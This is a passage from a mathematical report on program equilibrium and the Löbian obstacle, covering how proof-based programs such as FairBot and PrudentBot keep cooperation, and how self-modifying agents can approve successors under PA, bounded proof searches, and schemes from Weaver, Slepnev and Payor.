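Against DefectBot, the program cooperates with probability ε and gets 0, and otherwise defects and gets 1, so it averages 1 − ε. DefectBot averages 3ε + (1 − ε), or 1 + 2ε. This is no more than the 2 DefectBot could have had by cooperating if ε is at most one half.

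A small ε therefore limits losses against defectors but makes matches between two such programs take longer. In the 2026 interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan calls this a little wasteful, since a Löbian proof avoids the extra time. Oesterheld replies that a clever compiler could detect the pattern and skip most of the back-and-forth.

An ε-grounded FairBot and a FairBot that searches for proofs use such different methods that one might expect them to miss each other. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proves that they cooperate. Let R now be the ε-grounded FairBot, with a and b as before:

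1. □a → b, from FairBot's code.
2. b → a, because R either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's cooperation.
3. □a → a, from lines 1 and 2.
4. a, by Löb's theorem.

FairBot finds the proof of a and cooperates, and R copies it.

PA's language has no coin flips, so Oesterheld treats R as an ordinary program that also reads an infinite string of random bits. If ε is 2⁻ⁿ, R cooperates outright when the first n bits are all 0. Line 2 needs only a proof by cases, one for strings that begin with n zeros and one for the rest.

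The original PrudentBot defects against an ε-grounded FairBot, because the FairBot occasionally cooperates with DefectBot and so can't be proven to always defect against it. The successor then averages 1 − ε instead of 2. Oesterheld's modified PrudentBot requires a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, so it cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot if θ ≤ 1 − ε. With θ = 0.98, for example, it cooperates with a successor that has ε = 0.01 but defects against one that has ε = 0.05.

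Oesterheld also includes CIMCIC, a program from *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. FairBot, CIMCIC, the modified PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with one another in every pairing, and every pair is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of them.

Simulation can also preserve cooperation with opaque successors. As Cooper and colleagues note, simulation-based programs treat two programs alike if they act the same. The neural network that got 0 against a FairBot would get 2 against an ε-grounded FairBot, which only needs to run it. But a program that simulates a FairBot with a budget of k symbols may have to repeat a search that takes time exponential in k.

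### Longer code and different budgets

When proof searches are limited, a successor can satisfy the condition □b → a and still lose cooperation because the proof is too long for its opponent to find.

FairBotₖ has a fixed budget of k symbols for its proof. If programs refer to each other by their full text, it defects against any successor longer than k symbols, because the sentence it has to prove contains the successor's text. Even CooperateBot would lose FairBotₖ's cooperation by adding k symbols of comments. A shorter successor still uses up part of the budget, and if its text takes up nine tenths, only a tenth is left for proving what it does.

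An opponent can tolerate much longer successors if its budget grows with the length of their code. In Critch's version, the budget is k + G(ℓ) for a successor of ℓ symbols. If G(ℓ) = ℓ² and a successor grows from 1,000 symbols to 2,000, the sentence to prove grows by about 1,000 symbols while the budget grows by three million, so comments and other padding no longer do any harm.

New code that affects the program's move can still break cooperation. A successor might run a calculation of 2^ℓ steps and cooperate only if the answer is even. If no shortcut exists, the opponent has to write out the calculation to find the answer, and ℓ² symbols are not enough.

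Critch's threshold depends on the pair of program families. A successor from the same family with a different budget keeps the cooperation if its budget and its opponent's parameter are both above that threshold. If the successor comes from a different family that also meets Critch's fairness criterion, a threshold still exists, but it may be higher. A successor with a smaller budget may no longer find the proof about its opponent.

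Some replacements that make no difference with unlimited searches might matter with limited ones. With unlimited searches, CIMCIC satisfies FairBot's rule, by an argument like the one given earlier for Payor's program. The two therefore make the same move against every modal agent, including CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. With limited searches, FairBot defects against CupodBot and gets 3, but nobody knows what happens if FairBot first replaces itself with CIMCIC. Duclaux and colleagues show that the outcome depends on whether either of two short proofs exists, and that deciding this for either proof is at least as hard as solving the open problem about short consistency proofs.

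### Who gains by replacing

A player who already gets 2 against a FairBot cannot gain from any visible replacement, because no opponent can get 3 against FairBot. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* describes FairBot's behavior as rewarding both cooperation and legibility. The reward for legibility gives a player a reason to keep a successor's code easy to reason about.

Among the five programs in the table, switching from FairBot to PrudentBot makes a difference only against CooperateBot, where it gains a point. Whether to switch depends mainly on how many unconditional cooperators the player expects to meet. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld guesses that perhaps 30% of the programs entered in a typical tournament fundamentally don't work. He thinks a player in such a tournament should mostly try to exploit careless entries.

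He is less sure about opponents designed by someone who knows the subject. Such a player might choose at random from a list that starts with CooperateBot, where each later program cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with the program before it. FairBot gets 2 against every program on this list. PrudentBot gets 3 by defecting against CooperateBot, but this leads every later program to defect against it, so it gets 1 against each of them. If the player chooses CooperateBot with probability w, PrudentBot averages 1 + 2w, by this report's calculation, and does better than FairBot only if w is above one half.

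PrudentBot is also more complicated than FairBot, and Filan observes that more complicated programs are harder for others to prove things about. A FairBot with a tight limit on its proof search might be able to prove that another FairBot will cooperate but fail to prove the same about PrudentBot.

Replacements that leave a player's payoff unchanged can still undermine cooperation when many players make them. A reader of LaVictoire's online announcement of the work by Barasz and colleagues considers a population of FairBots whose programs change at random. A FairBot that turns into CooperateBot still gets 2 from everyone, so CooperateBots can become common. By this report's calculation, once they exceed half the population, a new DefectBot averages more than 2 and starts to spread. The reader expects most such populations to end in mutual defection.

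He argues that starting with PrudentBots would not prevent this, because they can drift into FairBots and they fail to punish most kinds of exploitable program. The successor described earlier, which defects only against DefectBot's exact text, supports his second reason. It scores 2 against every PrudentBot, so it can spread unnoticed until a DefectBot with an added comment arrives.

His argument assumes that players choose at random among replacements that score equally well. Players who looked further ahead could refuse to drop FairBot's proof search even when dropping it doesn't immediately lower their score. Cooperation among CliqueBots doesn't depend on this foresight, because the first copy to change loses at least a point in every match with the others.

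## Why the power to rewrite itself makes a program hard to trust

A program could provide this foresight itself by testing each proposed successor and rejecting any that would end cooperation. A program that searches for proofs would naturally require a proof that the successor will behave well. Because of Löb's theorem, the program often can't find such a proof for a successor that reasons as it does, and its opponent often can't prove that the program will reject a bad successor.

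### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the program's half of the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose that a program takes an action only if it has a PA proof that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule and also uses PA. The successor may be faster, or may meet situations that the original can't foresee, so the original can't go through the successor's future actions one at a time. It needs a general argument:

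1. The successor takes an action x only if PA proves that x is safe.
2. If PA proves that x is safe, then x is safe.
3. So every action that the successor takes is safe.

Line 1 follows from the successor's code. Line 2 has the form □φ → φ, where φ is "x is safe". By Löb's theorem, PA proves line 2 for a particular action only if it also proves that the action is safe. To prove line 2 for all actions, PA would have to prove that every possible action is safe, including the harmful ones. The original therefore can't approve a successor whose reasoning is exactly as reliable as its own, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

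In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) gives a version of the problem in which nothing rewrites itself. A machine may act once it has verified some sentence φ. It builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved φ. The machine now knows that φ is provable (□φ), but it can't infer φ from this. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows the check will succeed.

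An obvious remedy is to let the machine act on a proof of □φ as well as on a proof of φ. Weaver accepts that this solves the problem with the assistant, but he describes two cases it doesn't solve. In one, the machine proves "φ or □φ". A proof of either half would let it act, but it can't determine which half holds. In the other, the machine needs to establish that φ(n) holds for every number n, but it can prove only that, for every n, *PA has a proof* of φ(n).

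His example of the second case is the sentence "n does not code a proof of a contradiction". PA can show that it proves this sentence for each n. If n doesn't code such a proof, a finite calculation confirms it, and if n does, PA is inconsistent and proves everything. But PA can't prove that *no* number codes a proof of a contradiction, because that would prove its own consistency. The gap between proving each case and proving them all matters again below, when the searches have limits.

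*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same obstacle outside arithmetic, in the standard logics of knowledge and belief that most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on. These logics obey counterparts of the three derivability conditions, so adding self-referential sentences makes Löb's theorem hold in them too. A logic of knowledge usually has the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true (□φ → φ for every φ), and Löb's theorem then makes every φ a theorem. A logic of belief may have only the weaker axiom that nobody believes a contradiction (□⊥ → ⊥), but that is enough to make ⊥ a theorem. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid these problems.

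### Successors in weaker theories

A program can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory than its own. Let T₀ be PA. Let T₁ be PA with the added axiom □φ → φ for every sentence φ, so that T₁ includes the claim that PA is sound. Let T₂ add the same claim about T₁, and so on. If PA is sound, all these theories are sound. (T₁ is stronger than PA+1, which adds only the case where φ is ⊥.)

A program that searches for proofs in T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, because line 2 of the argument is now an axiom. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses PA. The sequence stops there, since a program that uses PA can't approve another that uses PA.

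So the designer has to decide at the outset how many rewrites the program will ever need. Each successor can also prove less than the program it replaced, so it can't act on some facts that the old program would have acted on. For instance, once a PrudentBot's successor has only PA for checking how opponents treat DefectBot, it stops cooperating with FairBots.

A designer would instead like a design that approves successors of the same design, without end. Researchers call this property tiling. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, builds on a proof that certain proof-based agents can tile if they can prove some basic facts about their environment, and shows that causal graphs with a particular structure meet this condition. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he gave no example of such an agent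 that tiles. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch some basic results for agents that maximise expected utility.

However, probabilities don't help a program whose opponent is FairBot, because FairBot requires a proof of cooperation even if the program is nearly certain that its successor will cooperate.

### A refusal that the opponent can't prove

The opponent's half of the problem appears even when the program refuses the bad successor. The following example is worked out here.

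Program M contains the text of a proposed successor. After reading its opponent, M searches for a PA proof that the successor cooperates with that opponent. If a proof exists, M lets the successor play. Otherwise M plays as FairBot, cooperating if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with M. The proposal is part of M's code, so the opponent can read it. In the terms used earlier, this is a built-in replacement.

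If the proposed successor is DefectBot and the opponent is FairBot, M and FairBot both defect. This is surprising because M refuses the proposal and plays as FairBot, and two FairBots cooperate. M refuses because PA is sound and therefore has no proof that DefectBot cooperates.

Let A be the sentence "M cooperates with FairBot" and B the sentence "FairBot cooperates with M". PA proves these lines:

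1. A ↔ ¬□(DefectBot cooperates) ∧ □B, from M's code. If M handed over, DefectBot would defect.
2. □(DefectBot cooperates) ↔ □⊥, because PA refutes "DefectBot cooperates".
3. A ↔ ¬□⊥ ∧ □B, from lines 1 and 2.
4. B ↔ □A, from FairBot's code.

By line 3, A implies that PA is consistent. If PA proved A, it would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. So FairBot finds no proof of A and defects, which makes B false. Since PA is sound, it doesn't prove B, so M defects too and each player gets 1.

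The level-by-level method gives the same answer:

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | D | C | D | D |
| FairBot | C | D | D | D |

At level 0, □⊥ is true, so M hands over to DefectBot and A is false. FairBot cooperates at this level by the starting rule. At level 1, M does not hand over to DefectBot, and it cooperates because FairBot cooperated at level 0. FairBot defects at level 1 because M defected at level 0. From level 2 onwards, both defect.

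M makes the right decision about its successor, and FairBot would have cooperated with a program that provably did so. But PA cannot prove that M will refuse the proposal. If the designer deleted the proposal from M's code, M would be a FairBot and both players would get 2, which is one point more than they get now, even though M never accepts the proposal.

Some proposals do no harm. Suppose M's code proposes a plain FairBot, adjusted to look for a proof that the opponent cooperates with M's text, which is what the opponent read. If PA proves B, then this successor cooperates, and PA can prove that it does. M then hands over to it, and A is true. This gives □B → A, which together with □A → B yields mutual cooperation by Löb's theorem. This argument fails for DefectBot because M's cooperation then depends on a search failing.

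This failure can happen without rewriting. Line 3 is also the formula of the simplest WaitFairBot, which loses FairBot's cooperation just because it checks that PA is consistent.

Payor's lemma doesn't help here because A has no proof in PA. If Payor's program replaces FairBot as the opponent, its rule again amounts to B ↔ □A, and both players defect as before.

Giving M Payor's rule makes matters worse. Suppose that after refusing a successor, M cooperates if PA proves □A → B, where A is still the statement that M as a whole cooperates. This proof follows immediately from FairBot's code, so M refuses DefectBot, finds the proof and cooperates. But A still implies PA's consistency, so FairBot finds no proof of A and defects, and M gets 0. Payor's program is normally unexploitable because whenever it cooperates, PA proves that it does. This version of M loses that protection because it cooperates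 without PA being able to prove it.

An opponent that simulates M, such as the ε-grounded FairBot, does no better against the original M. The opponent copies M's move except when it cooperates at random. To be sure the opponent will cooperate, M would need a PA proof that the simulated M cooperates, but no such proof exists. So M defects, and the opponent nearly always defects too.

### An opponent with a stronger theory

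PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, and so it proves that M refuses DefectBot. Suppose that the opponent is a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1, while M still uses PA. A proof of A in PA+1 is the same thing as a PA proof of ¬□⊥ → A, so the opponent's rule is B ↔ □(¬□⊥ → A). PA proves the following lines, also worked out here:

1. A ↔ ¬□⊥ ∧ □B, as before.
2. □B → (¬□⊥ → A), from line 1.
3. □□B → □(¬□⊥ → A), by D1 and D2 from line 2.
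4. □(¬□⊥ → A) → B, from the opponent's code.
5. □B → □□B, by D3.
6. □B → B, from lines 5, 3 and 4.
7. B, by Löb's theorem.

So the opponent cooperates, and M finds a PA proof that it does. Since PA is consistent, M also refuses DefectBot, and both players get 2. The levels are now:

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | D | C | C | C |
| FairBot using PA+1 | C | C | C | C |

M's defection at level 0 no longer matters, because the opponent's theory rules that level out. The opponent is still unexploitable, because PA+1 is sound if PA is. The drawback is that the original PrudentBot defects against a FairBot that uses PA+1.

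This repair lets M cooperate, but it doesn't let M rewrite itself very freely. Suppose M's code proposes a copy of M, and the copy's code in turn proposes DefectBot. Let A′ be the sentence "the copy cooperates". The copy would refuse DefectBot and then cooperate if PA proves B, so A′ ↔ ¬□⊥ ∧ □B. (Like the FairBot successor above, the copy has to use the text that the opponent actually read in its proof search.) A′ implies that PA is consistent, so PA doesn't prove A′, and M refuses the copy. The copy would have done nothing wrong, and M refuses it only because both use the same theory, which is the Löbian obstacle again.

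The opponent doesn't need a still stronger theory to follow this extra step, because PA can carry out the argument just given. PA proves that a proof of A′ would yield a proof of PA's consistency, and therefore a proof of a contradiction, so □A′ is equivalent to □⊥. Substituting this into M's code again gives A ↔ ¬□⊥ ∧ □B. The formula stays the same for any number of copies, each proposing the next, with DefectBot at the end. An opponent that uses PA+1 cooperates with all of these programs. M always rejects the first copy, so the rest of the sequence never runs.

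To *accept* such a copy, M needs a stronger theory than the copy has. Let Mₙ be the version of M that uses PA+n to test both its successor and its opponent, so that M₀ is the original. Suppose that the opponent provably cooperates. If Mₙ is offered DefectBot as a successor, it cooperates exactly when PA+n is consistent. A program that uses PA+m can prove that Mₙ will cooperate only if m is greater than n. So M₃ can hand over to M₂, M₂ to M₁, and M₁ to M₀, even if M₀ is then offered DefectBot. M₀ can't hand over to another program that will face the same proposal.

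DefectBot could appear before the end of the sequence. If M₃'s own code proposes it, the opponent must prove that PA+3 is consistent, which requires PA+4. Each additional handover that the designer wants to allow therefore adds one step to M's theory and one to the opponent's.

No opponent of this kind can choose a theory strong enough for every n. When its proposal is DefectBot, Mₙ has the same formula as a member of the WaitFairBot family, and Barasz and colleagues state a general result about that family. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with every WaitFairBot from some point on. They omit the proof because it had grown too long, but the levels show why it is true:

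- At levels 0 to n, the consistency of PA+n counts as false, so Mₙ defects whatever its opponent does. Up to that point its moves are the same as DefectBot's.
- Suppose that n is large enough for the opponent to have settled on defecting against DefectBot by level n. Then the opponent also defects against Mₙ at level n.
- From level n + 1 onwards, Mₙ cooperates only if its opponent has cooperated at every earlier level from n up. The opponent didn't cooperate at level n, so Mₙ defects at every level.

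An opponent that can tell DefectBot apart by level n will therefore have given up on Mₙ before Mₙ's cooperation begins.

### A theory that approves its own theorems

Weaver instead changes what a proof has to establish. He adds to PA a predicate meaning that a sentence is *assertible*, or has a perfect rational justification. His axioms allow the step from φ to "φ is assertible" but not the step back, and for sentences about assertibility he drops the rule that every sentence is either true or false. The resulting theory, W, proves that all its own theorems are assertible and that its own consistency is assertible. It doesn't prove that it is consistent, so it doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem. Weaver also shows that if PA is sound, W doesn't prove any false sentence of arithmetic or prove that one is assertible.

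In the program game, this allows M and its opponent to use the same theory. Weaver doesn't discuss such games, and the argument is this report's own. Suppose M uses W for both of its tests, the proposal is DefectBot, and the opponent cooperates if W proves that A is *assertible*.

1. Suppose that W proves B. W can then verify that it does, and M's code turns this into a proof in W that W's consistency implies A.
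2. W therefore proves that this implication is assertible. It also proves that its consistency is assertible, so it proves that A is assertible.
3. The opponent finds this last proof and cooperates, so B is true.

W can carry out these steps itself, so W proves that if W proves B, then B. By Löb's theorem, W proves B. The opponent and M therefore both cooperate, and M does not cooperate with DefectBot. The opponent cannot be exploited, because W never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible.

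The ladder of theories returns in another form if M relaxes its own standard. Suppose M accepts a successor once W proves that the successor's cooperation is assertible. To refuse DefectBot, M then relies on W not proving that a contradiction is assertible, which is a stronger assumption than W's consistency. The argument above still works if the opponent accepts a proof that "A is assertible" is itself assertible, so the opponent needs one more layer of assertibility than M.

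### Two budgets

Limits on proof length allow a repair in which everyone uses PA. Let M test its proposed successor by searching proofs of at most j symbols, and test its opponent by searching proofs of at most k symbols, where k is much larger than j. The opponent is FairBotₖ. Write R(j) for the sentence "no PA proof of at most j symbols shows that DefectBot cooperates with FairBotₖ". Then:

- A ↔ R(j) ∧ □[k] B
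- B ↔ □[k] A

R(j) replaces ¬□⊥. PA can't prove ¬□⊥, but R(j) concerns only finitely many texts, so PA can prove it by checking each one. The opponent can then prove that M refuses DefectBot if the proof of R(j) fits comfortably within k symbols.

A proof that checks every text is too long. If the programs write k in binary, any sentence about FairBotₖ has more than log k symbols. So if j is no larger than log k, no proof about a successor's play against FairBotₖ fits in j symbols, and M's test is useless because it refuses every successor. If j is larger than log k, there are more than k texts of j symbols, so a proof that lists them exceeds FairBotₖ's budget. Unless M refuses every successor, then, FairBotₖ can't use this method to prove that M refuses DefectBot.

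Pudlák's proofs of Con(j), the statement that no PA proof of up to j symbols ends in a contradiction, close this gap because their length is polynomial in j. R(j) is only slightly stronger than Con(j), since a proof that DefectBot cooperates can be turned into a contradiction by adding a few symbols. So R(j) has a proof of at most c·jᵈ symbols, for some constants c and d. M's budget j can then be a small power of k, far more than log k when k is large.

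To see that the two programs cooperate, suppose that c·jᵈ is at most k/2, and let p be the sentence R(j) → (A ∧ B). The argument, worked out here, runs as follows:

1. Suppose that p has a proof of at most k/3 symbols and that R(j) is true.
2. Joining the proof of p to the proof of R(j) gives a proof of A ∧ B. Its length is at most k/3 + k/2 plus a few symbols, which is less than k when k is large.
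3. FairBotₖ therefore finds a proof of A and cooperates. M finds a proof of B and, because R(j) is true, cooperates too.
4. So a proof of p with at most k/3 symbols implies p, and Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem gives p for all sufficiently large k.
5. R(j) is true because PA is consistent, so both programs cooperate.

The bounded theorem requires PA to prove the implication in step 4 for all k at once, but j grows with k, and PA can't prove R(j) for all j at once. This is the gap in Weaver's example. Step 2 avoids it by using only the weaker fact that *each* R(j) has a short proof. The argument therefore assumes that PA can verify Pudlák's general method for constructing these proofs. This assumption seems safe because the method is explicit.

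A lower bound on proof length limits how small the opponent's budget can be if the two are to cooperate. If FairBotₖ cooperates, it has found a proof of A, and A implies R(j). So Con(j), or a statement very close to it, has a proof of little more than k symbols. Urquhart (2018), in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, cites a later paper by Pudlák (1987) showing that a proof of Con(n) needs at least about n/(log n)² symbols, which improves on the earlier bound of n^ε. If M tests successors with a budget of a million symbols, then, ignoring constants, an opponent with a budget under about 2,500 symbols can't prove that M refuses DefectBot, and both players defect.

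If j and k are equal, neither bound determines the outcome of the match, because a proof of R(k) might or might not fit within k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues met the same kind of open question in the bounded PrudentBot's matches. The designer can avoid it by giving M a much smaller budget for testing successors than its opponent has for testing M.

A larger budget is a poor substitute for a stronger theory. Suppose that M tests its successors in PA+1, with a budget of j, while its opponent searches only in PA. The opponent then has to prove in PA that PA+1 yields no contradiction within j symbols. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) reports Pudlák's conjecture that statements of this kind have no proofs of length polynomial in j. If he is right, no fixed power of j will be a large enough budget for the opponent.

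### How the budget changes along a chain

With limited searches, M can accept a copy of itself, provided that the copy tests its own successors with a small enough budget. Suppose M has a budget of j for this test, the copy has a budget of j′, and the copy's code proposes DefectBot. M has to find a proof of at most j symbols that the copy cooperates. Most of this proof is needed to establish R(j′), the statement that the copy will refuse DefectBot. The rest shows that the opponent will cooperate, and its length grows only like a power of log k.

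Pudlák's upper bound implies that M finds the proof if j is at least c·(j′)ᵈ plus this remainder. The same condition applies to the copy and its own successor, so each budget must be roughly the d-th root of the one before. The opponent's budget k comes first in the sequence because it has to cover a proof about M's j.

Take d = 2 and ignore the constants and the remainder. If the opponent has a budget of 10⁶⁴ symbols, M can have 10³², its first successor 10¹⁶, the second 10⁸ and the third 10⁴. If a budget below 10,000 symbols is useless, the sequence ends there, after three handovers. To allow one more, the designer would have to square the opponent's budget, doubling its number of digits. These budgets are already far beyond any real computer, because search time grows exponentially with the budget.

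Shorter consistency proofs would allow many more handovers. If Con(n) had a proof of 2n symbols, each budget could be half the previous one, and the same opponent could support almost 200 handovers before the budgets fell to 10,000.

Because the lower bound, n/(log n)², is less than n, it doesn't rule out a proof of Con(n) with fewer than n symbols. If PA had such proofs, and they were short enough to leave room for the part about the opponent, then M could accept a copy with the same budget as its own, which could accept another, and so on for as many handovers as the designer wanted. Löb's theorem rules this out when searches are unlimited, but the known bounds don't settle whether it is possible when they are limited.

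## Rules for accepting successors that preserve the commitment

M gives up so much at each handover because it requires a proof that its successor will cooperate. Other tests require it to give up less, and they are easiest to compare in a problem without an opponent.

### The chocolate problem

Vladimir Slepnev posed such a problem in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. A program X receives one of two questions:

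- Would you like some chocolate?
- Here is the source code of another program, Y. Do you accept Y as your successor?

X is a *winner* if it answers yes to chocolate, and so does every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on. Otherwise X is a *loser*. X can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether PA proves a given sentence, so proof lengths don't matter.

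Winning is easy for a program that refuses every successor. The difficulty is to win while accepting a wide range of successors, preferably including oneself. Slepnev starts with three winners, which all answer yes to chocolate and differ in their acceptance rules:

- Accept nobody.
- Accept Y if its source code is identical to X's (the *copy rule*).
- Accept Y if PA proves that Y is a winner (the *proof rule*).

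Rules for accepting successors can be compared with defection, CliqueBot and simulation in the prisoner's dilemma. A rule that accepts only exact copies has CliqueBot's weakness, since it rejects a successor that differs only by an added comment.

A program with the proof rule is a winner because PA is sound, but it refuses its own copy. If PA proved that the program is a winner, PA would also prove that the program refuses R, which answers no to chocolate. A PA proof of this refusal would establish PA's consistency, as with M's refusal of DefectBot, so the Löbian obstacle arises again.

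### A conditional that lets everyone in

FairBots cooperate because PA can prove a conditional about them, so Slepnev tries a conditional here too. X accepts Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X now accepts itself, because "if X is a winner, then X is a winner" is a tautology.

Unfortunately, X also accepts every other program. Let W(X) be the sentence "X is a winner" and s the sentence "X accepts Y". PA proves these lines:

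1. s ↔ □(W(X) → W(Y)), from X's code.
2. s → (W(X) → W(Y)), because a winner accepts only winners.
3. □s → □(W(X) → W(Y)), by D1 and D2 from line 2.
4. □s → s, from lines 1 and 3.
5. s, by Löb's theorem.

The argument uses no facts about Y, so X accepts even R, and X is a loser. The problem is visible in line 2. If X accepts a loser, X becomes a loser, and the conditional "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner" is true because its first half is false. Accepting a bad successor therefore makes true the sentence that X requires before accepting it.

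### Counting steps to a loss

Slepnev's remedy is to count how soon a program can lose. X loses in one step if it answers no to chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that answers no, and so on. (A reader took these for steps of computation and proposed a program that runs X to the end and then answers no. Slepnev replied that he was counting handovers.)

Write Safe(X, n) for "X cannot lose in n steps or fewer". Then Safe(X, n + 1) holds exactly when X answers yes to chocolate and Safe(Y, n) holds for every Y that X accepts. Under the *step rule*, X accepts Y if PA proves that

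> for every n, Safe(X, n) → Safe(Y, n).

X accepts itself, because the condition is then a tautology. It also accepts every program that PA proves is a winner. But it rejects R, because X's code shows that Safe(X, 1) is true and Safe(R, 1) is false, so PA refutes the condition.

The previous argument no longer works. If X accepts Y, then Safe(X, n + 1) implies Safe(Y, n), but the step rule requires a proof in PA that the weaker assumption Safe(X, n) implies Safe(Y, n). X's acceptance of Y therefore doesn't justify itself.

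X is a winner if PA is sound, by induction on n:

- Safe(X, 1) is true because X answers yes to chocolate.
- Suppose that Safe(X, n) is true, and that X accepts Y. PA proves that Safe(X, n) implies Safe(Y, n), and PA is sound, so Safe(Y, n) is true. This holds for every Y that X accepts, so Safe(X, n + 1) is true.

Slepnev adds that X accepts modifications of itself. The following proof, worked out for this report, covers a program X′ that follows the step rule but refers to its own text instead of X's. Let E be the sentence "Safe(X, n) and Safe(X′, n) are equivalent for every n". If PA proves E, then any proof that Y is as safe as X yields a proof that Y is as safe as X′, and vice versa. The two programs then accept the same successors, which makes E true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □E → E, and by Löb's theorem it proves E. Each program therefore accepts the other,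 much as two differently written FairBots cooperate.

### Wei Dai's variant

Wei Dai suggested another rule to Slepnev by email. X accepts Y if PA proves that Y answers yes to chocolate and that Y accepts only successors that X would also accept. A program with this *subset rule* accepts itself. If PA is sound, it is also a winner, because X would have accepted every later program in the line directly, and every program X accepts answers yes.

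Slepnev leaves as an exercise whether the two programs accept each other. He says only that he found a program that the step rule accepts and the subset rule doesn't, and he doesn't show it. The answer below is this report's own.

Let V be a program that accepts nobody and answers yes to chocolate exactly when PA is consistent, which it can learn from the oracle. Let Z be a program that answers yes to chocolate and accepts only V, and only if PA is consistent. PA proves that Z is a winner, because Z accepts V only when V answers yes, so the step rule accepts Z. The subset rule accepts V only if PA proves that V answers yes, which would require PA to prove its own consistency. PA therefore can't prove that everything Z accepts would pass the subset rule, so the subset rule refuses Z.

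Dai's program therefore refuses Slepnev's, which accepts a program that Dai's refuses, but Slepnev's program accepts Dai's. Let E now be the sentence "Dai's program is at least as safe as Slepnev's for every n". If PA proves E, then any Y that Dai's program accepts is provably at least as safe as Dai's program, and therefore at least as safe as Slepnev's, so Slepnev's program accepts Y too. Since Slepnev's program then accepts every successor that Dai's accepts, Dai's is at least as safe, and E is true. This shows □E → E, and Löb's theorem again gives E.

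Both rules require only that the successor be no worse than the present program. A rule that required an improvement would be much harder to satisfy, as *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows for Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than carrying on unchanged. The machine can't prove that its own theory is consistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything. It therefore can't rule out that carrying on unchanged would lead it to adopt the best possible policy through a faulty proof, so it can't prove that any rewrite is better.

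### Accepting oneself and convincing an equal

The step rule lets X accept itself, but PA still can't prove that X is safe for even two steps. Safe(X, 2) implies that X refuses R, and PA can't prove that refusal either.

So a program can accept itself even when an equal can't verify it. X is a winner and accepts itself, but a program that required a PA proof of X's safety would refuse it. An opponent in the dilemma is in the same position as the program that refuses X. It can't rely on the fact that X accepts its own successors, and it needs something about X that PA can prove.

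James Payor found such a property in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025). He starts with a program that uses the proof rule, which he thinks fails because it needs one proof, of some fixed length, that all future proofs of any length will be trustworthy. He proposes proving instead that whenever the program accepts a successor, there will be a proof about that successor. Payor credits the idea to a reader named Giles, who suggested it 13 years earlier.

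Call a program *good* if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is provably good. In symbols,

> G(X) ↔ X takes the chocolate, and for every Y that X accepts, □G(Y).

The definition refers to itself, but only inside a □, so the diagonal lemma supplies a suitable formula G. Payor's program takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when PA proves G(Y). To prove that this program is itself good, PA has to prove that

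> for every Y, □G(Y) → □G(Y),

which is a tautology. The program accepts its own copy, and any other program that asks for a proof of G accepts it too.

PA still doesn't prove that Payor's program is a winner. G(X) implies that each successor of X is provably good, but PA can't infer from this that the successor is good. Someone who trusts PA's soundness can make that inference. They can conclude that every program Payor's program accepts is good, so it takes the chocolate and its own successors are provably good and therefore good, and so on along the whole line.

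Payor also sketches a proof that his program accepts everything that the proof rule accepts. The sketch assumes that when a program accepts a successor, PA can prove that it does. This is true of programs that accept a successor by finding a proof, but not of every program with an oracle. By this report's own analysis, the program Z from Dai's exercise is a counterexample. PA proves that Z is a winner. But Z accepts V if PA is consistent, and PA can't prove that V is good, so PA doesn't prove G(Z).

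Payor gives his own example of a program that his program refuses. The refused program accepts Y if PA proves that PA proves G(Y), so it acts on □□G(Y) instead of □G(Y). To show that the refused program is good, PA would have to prove □□G(Y) → □G(Y) for every Y. When Y is R, this amounts to □□⊥ → □⊥, which by Löb's theorem PA proves only if it proves the false sentence □⊥. Payor calls his result brittle for this reason. The result holds because the new definition adds a □ exactly where the program searches for a proof, but that doesn't give the program general trust in its own theory.

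Programs that use different solutions of G's self-referential definition accept each other, because PA proves the solutions equivalent. Suppose that G and G′ both satisfy the definition. If PA proves them equivalent, then □G(Y) and □G′(Y) are equivalent for every Y, so the definition makes G and G′ equivalent. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves the equivalence without that assumption. A reader had objected that a definition like this usually has infinitely many solutions. If those solutions were not equivalent, a program would trust its own copies but not programs that used another solution, and Payor's rule would be little better than the copy rule. The reader later withdrew the objection.

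Another reader asked whether a small chance of failure at each handover would be acceptable if the chances shrank fast enough. For example, chances of 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on add up to 1% over infinitely many handovers. Payor replied that anything that works with probabilities should also have a version in logic. He also asked what reason anyone would have to trust the probabilities as a sensible guide to safety.

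### The same criterion in the dilemma

Payor's definition has a counterpart for the prisoner's dilemma. The rest of this subsection is worked out here.

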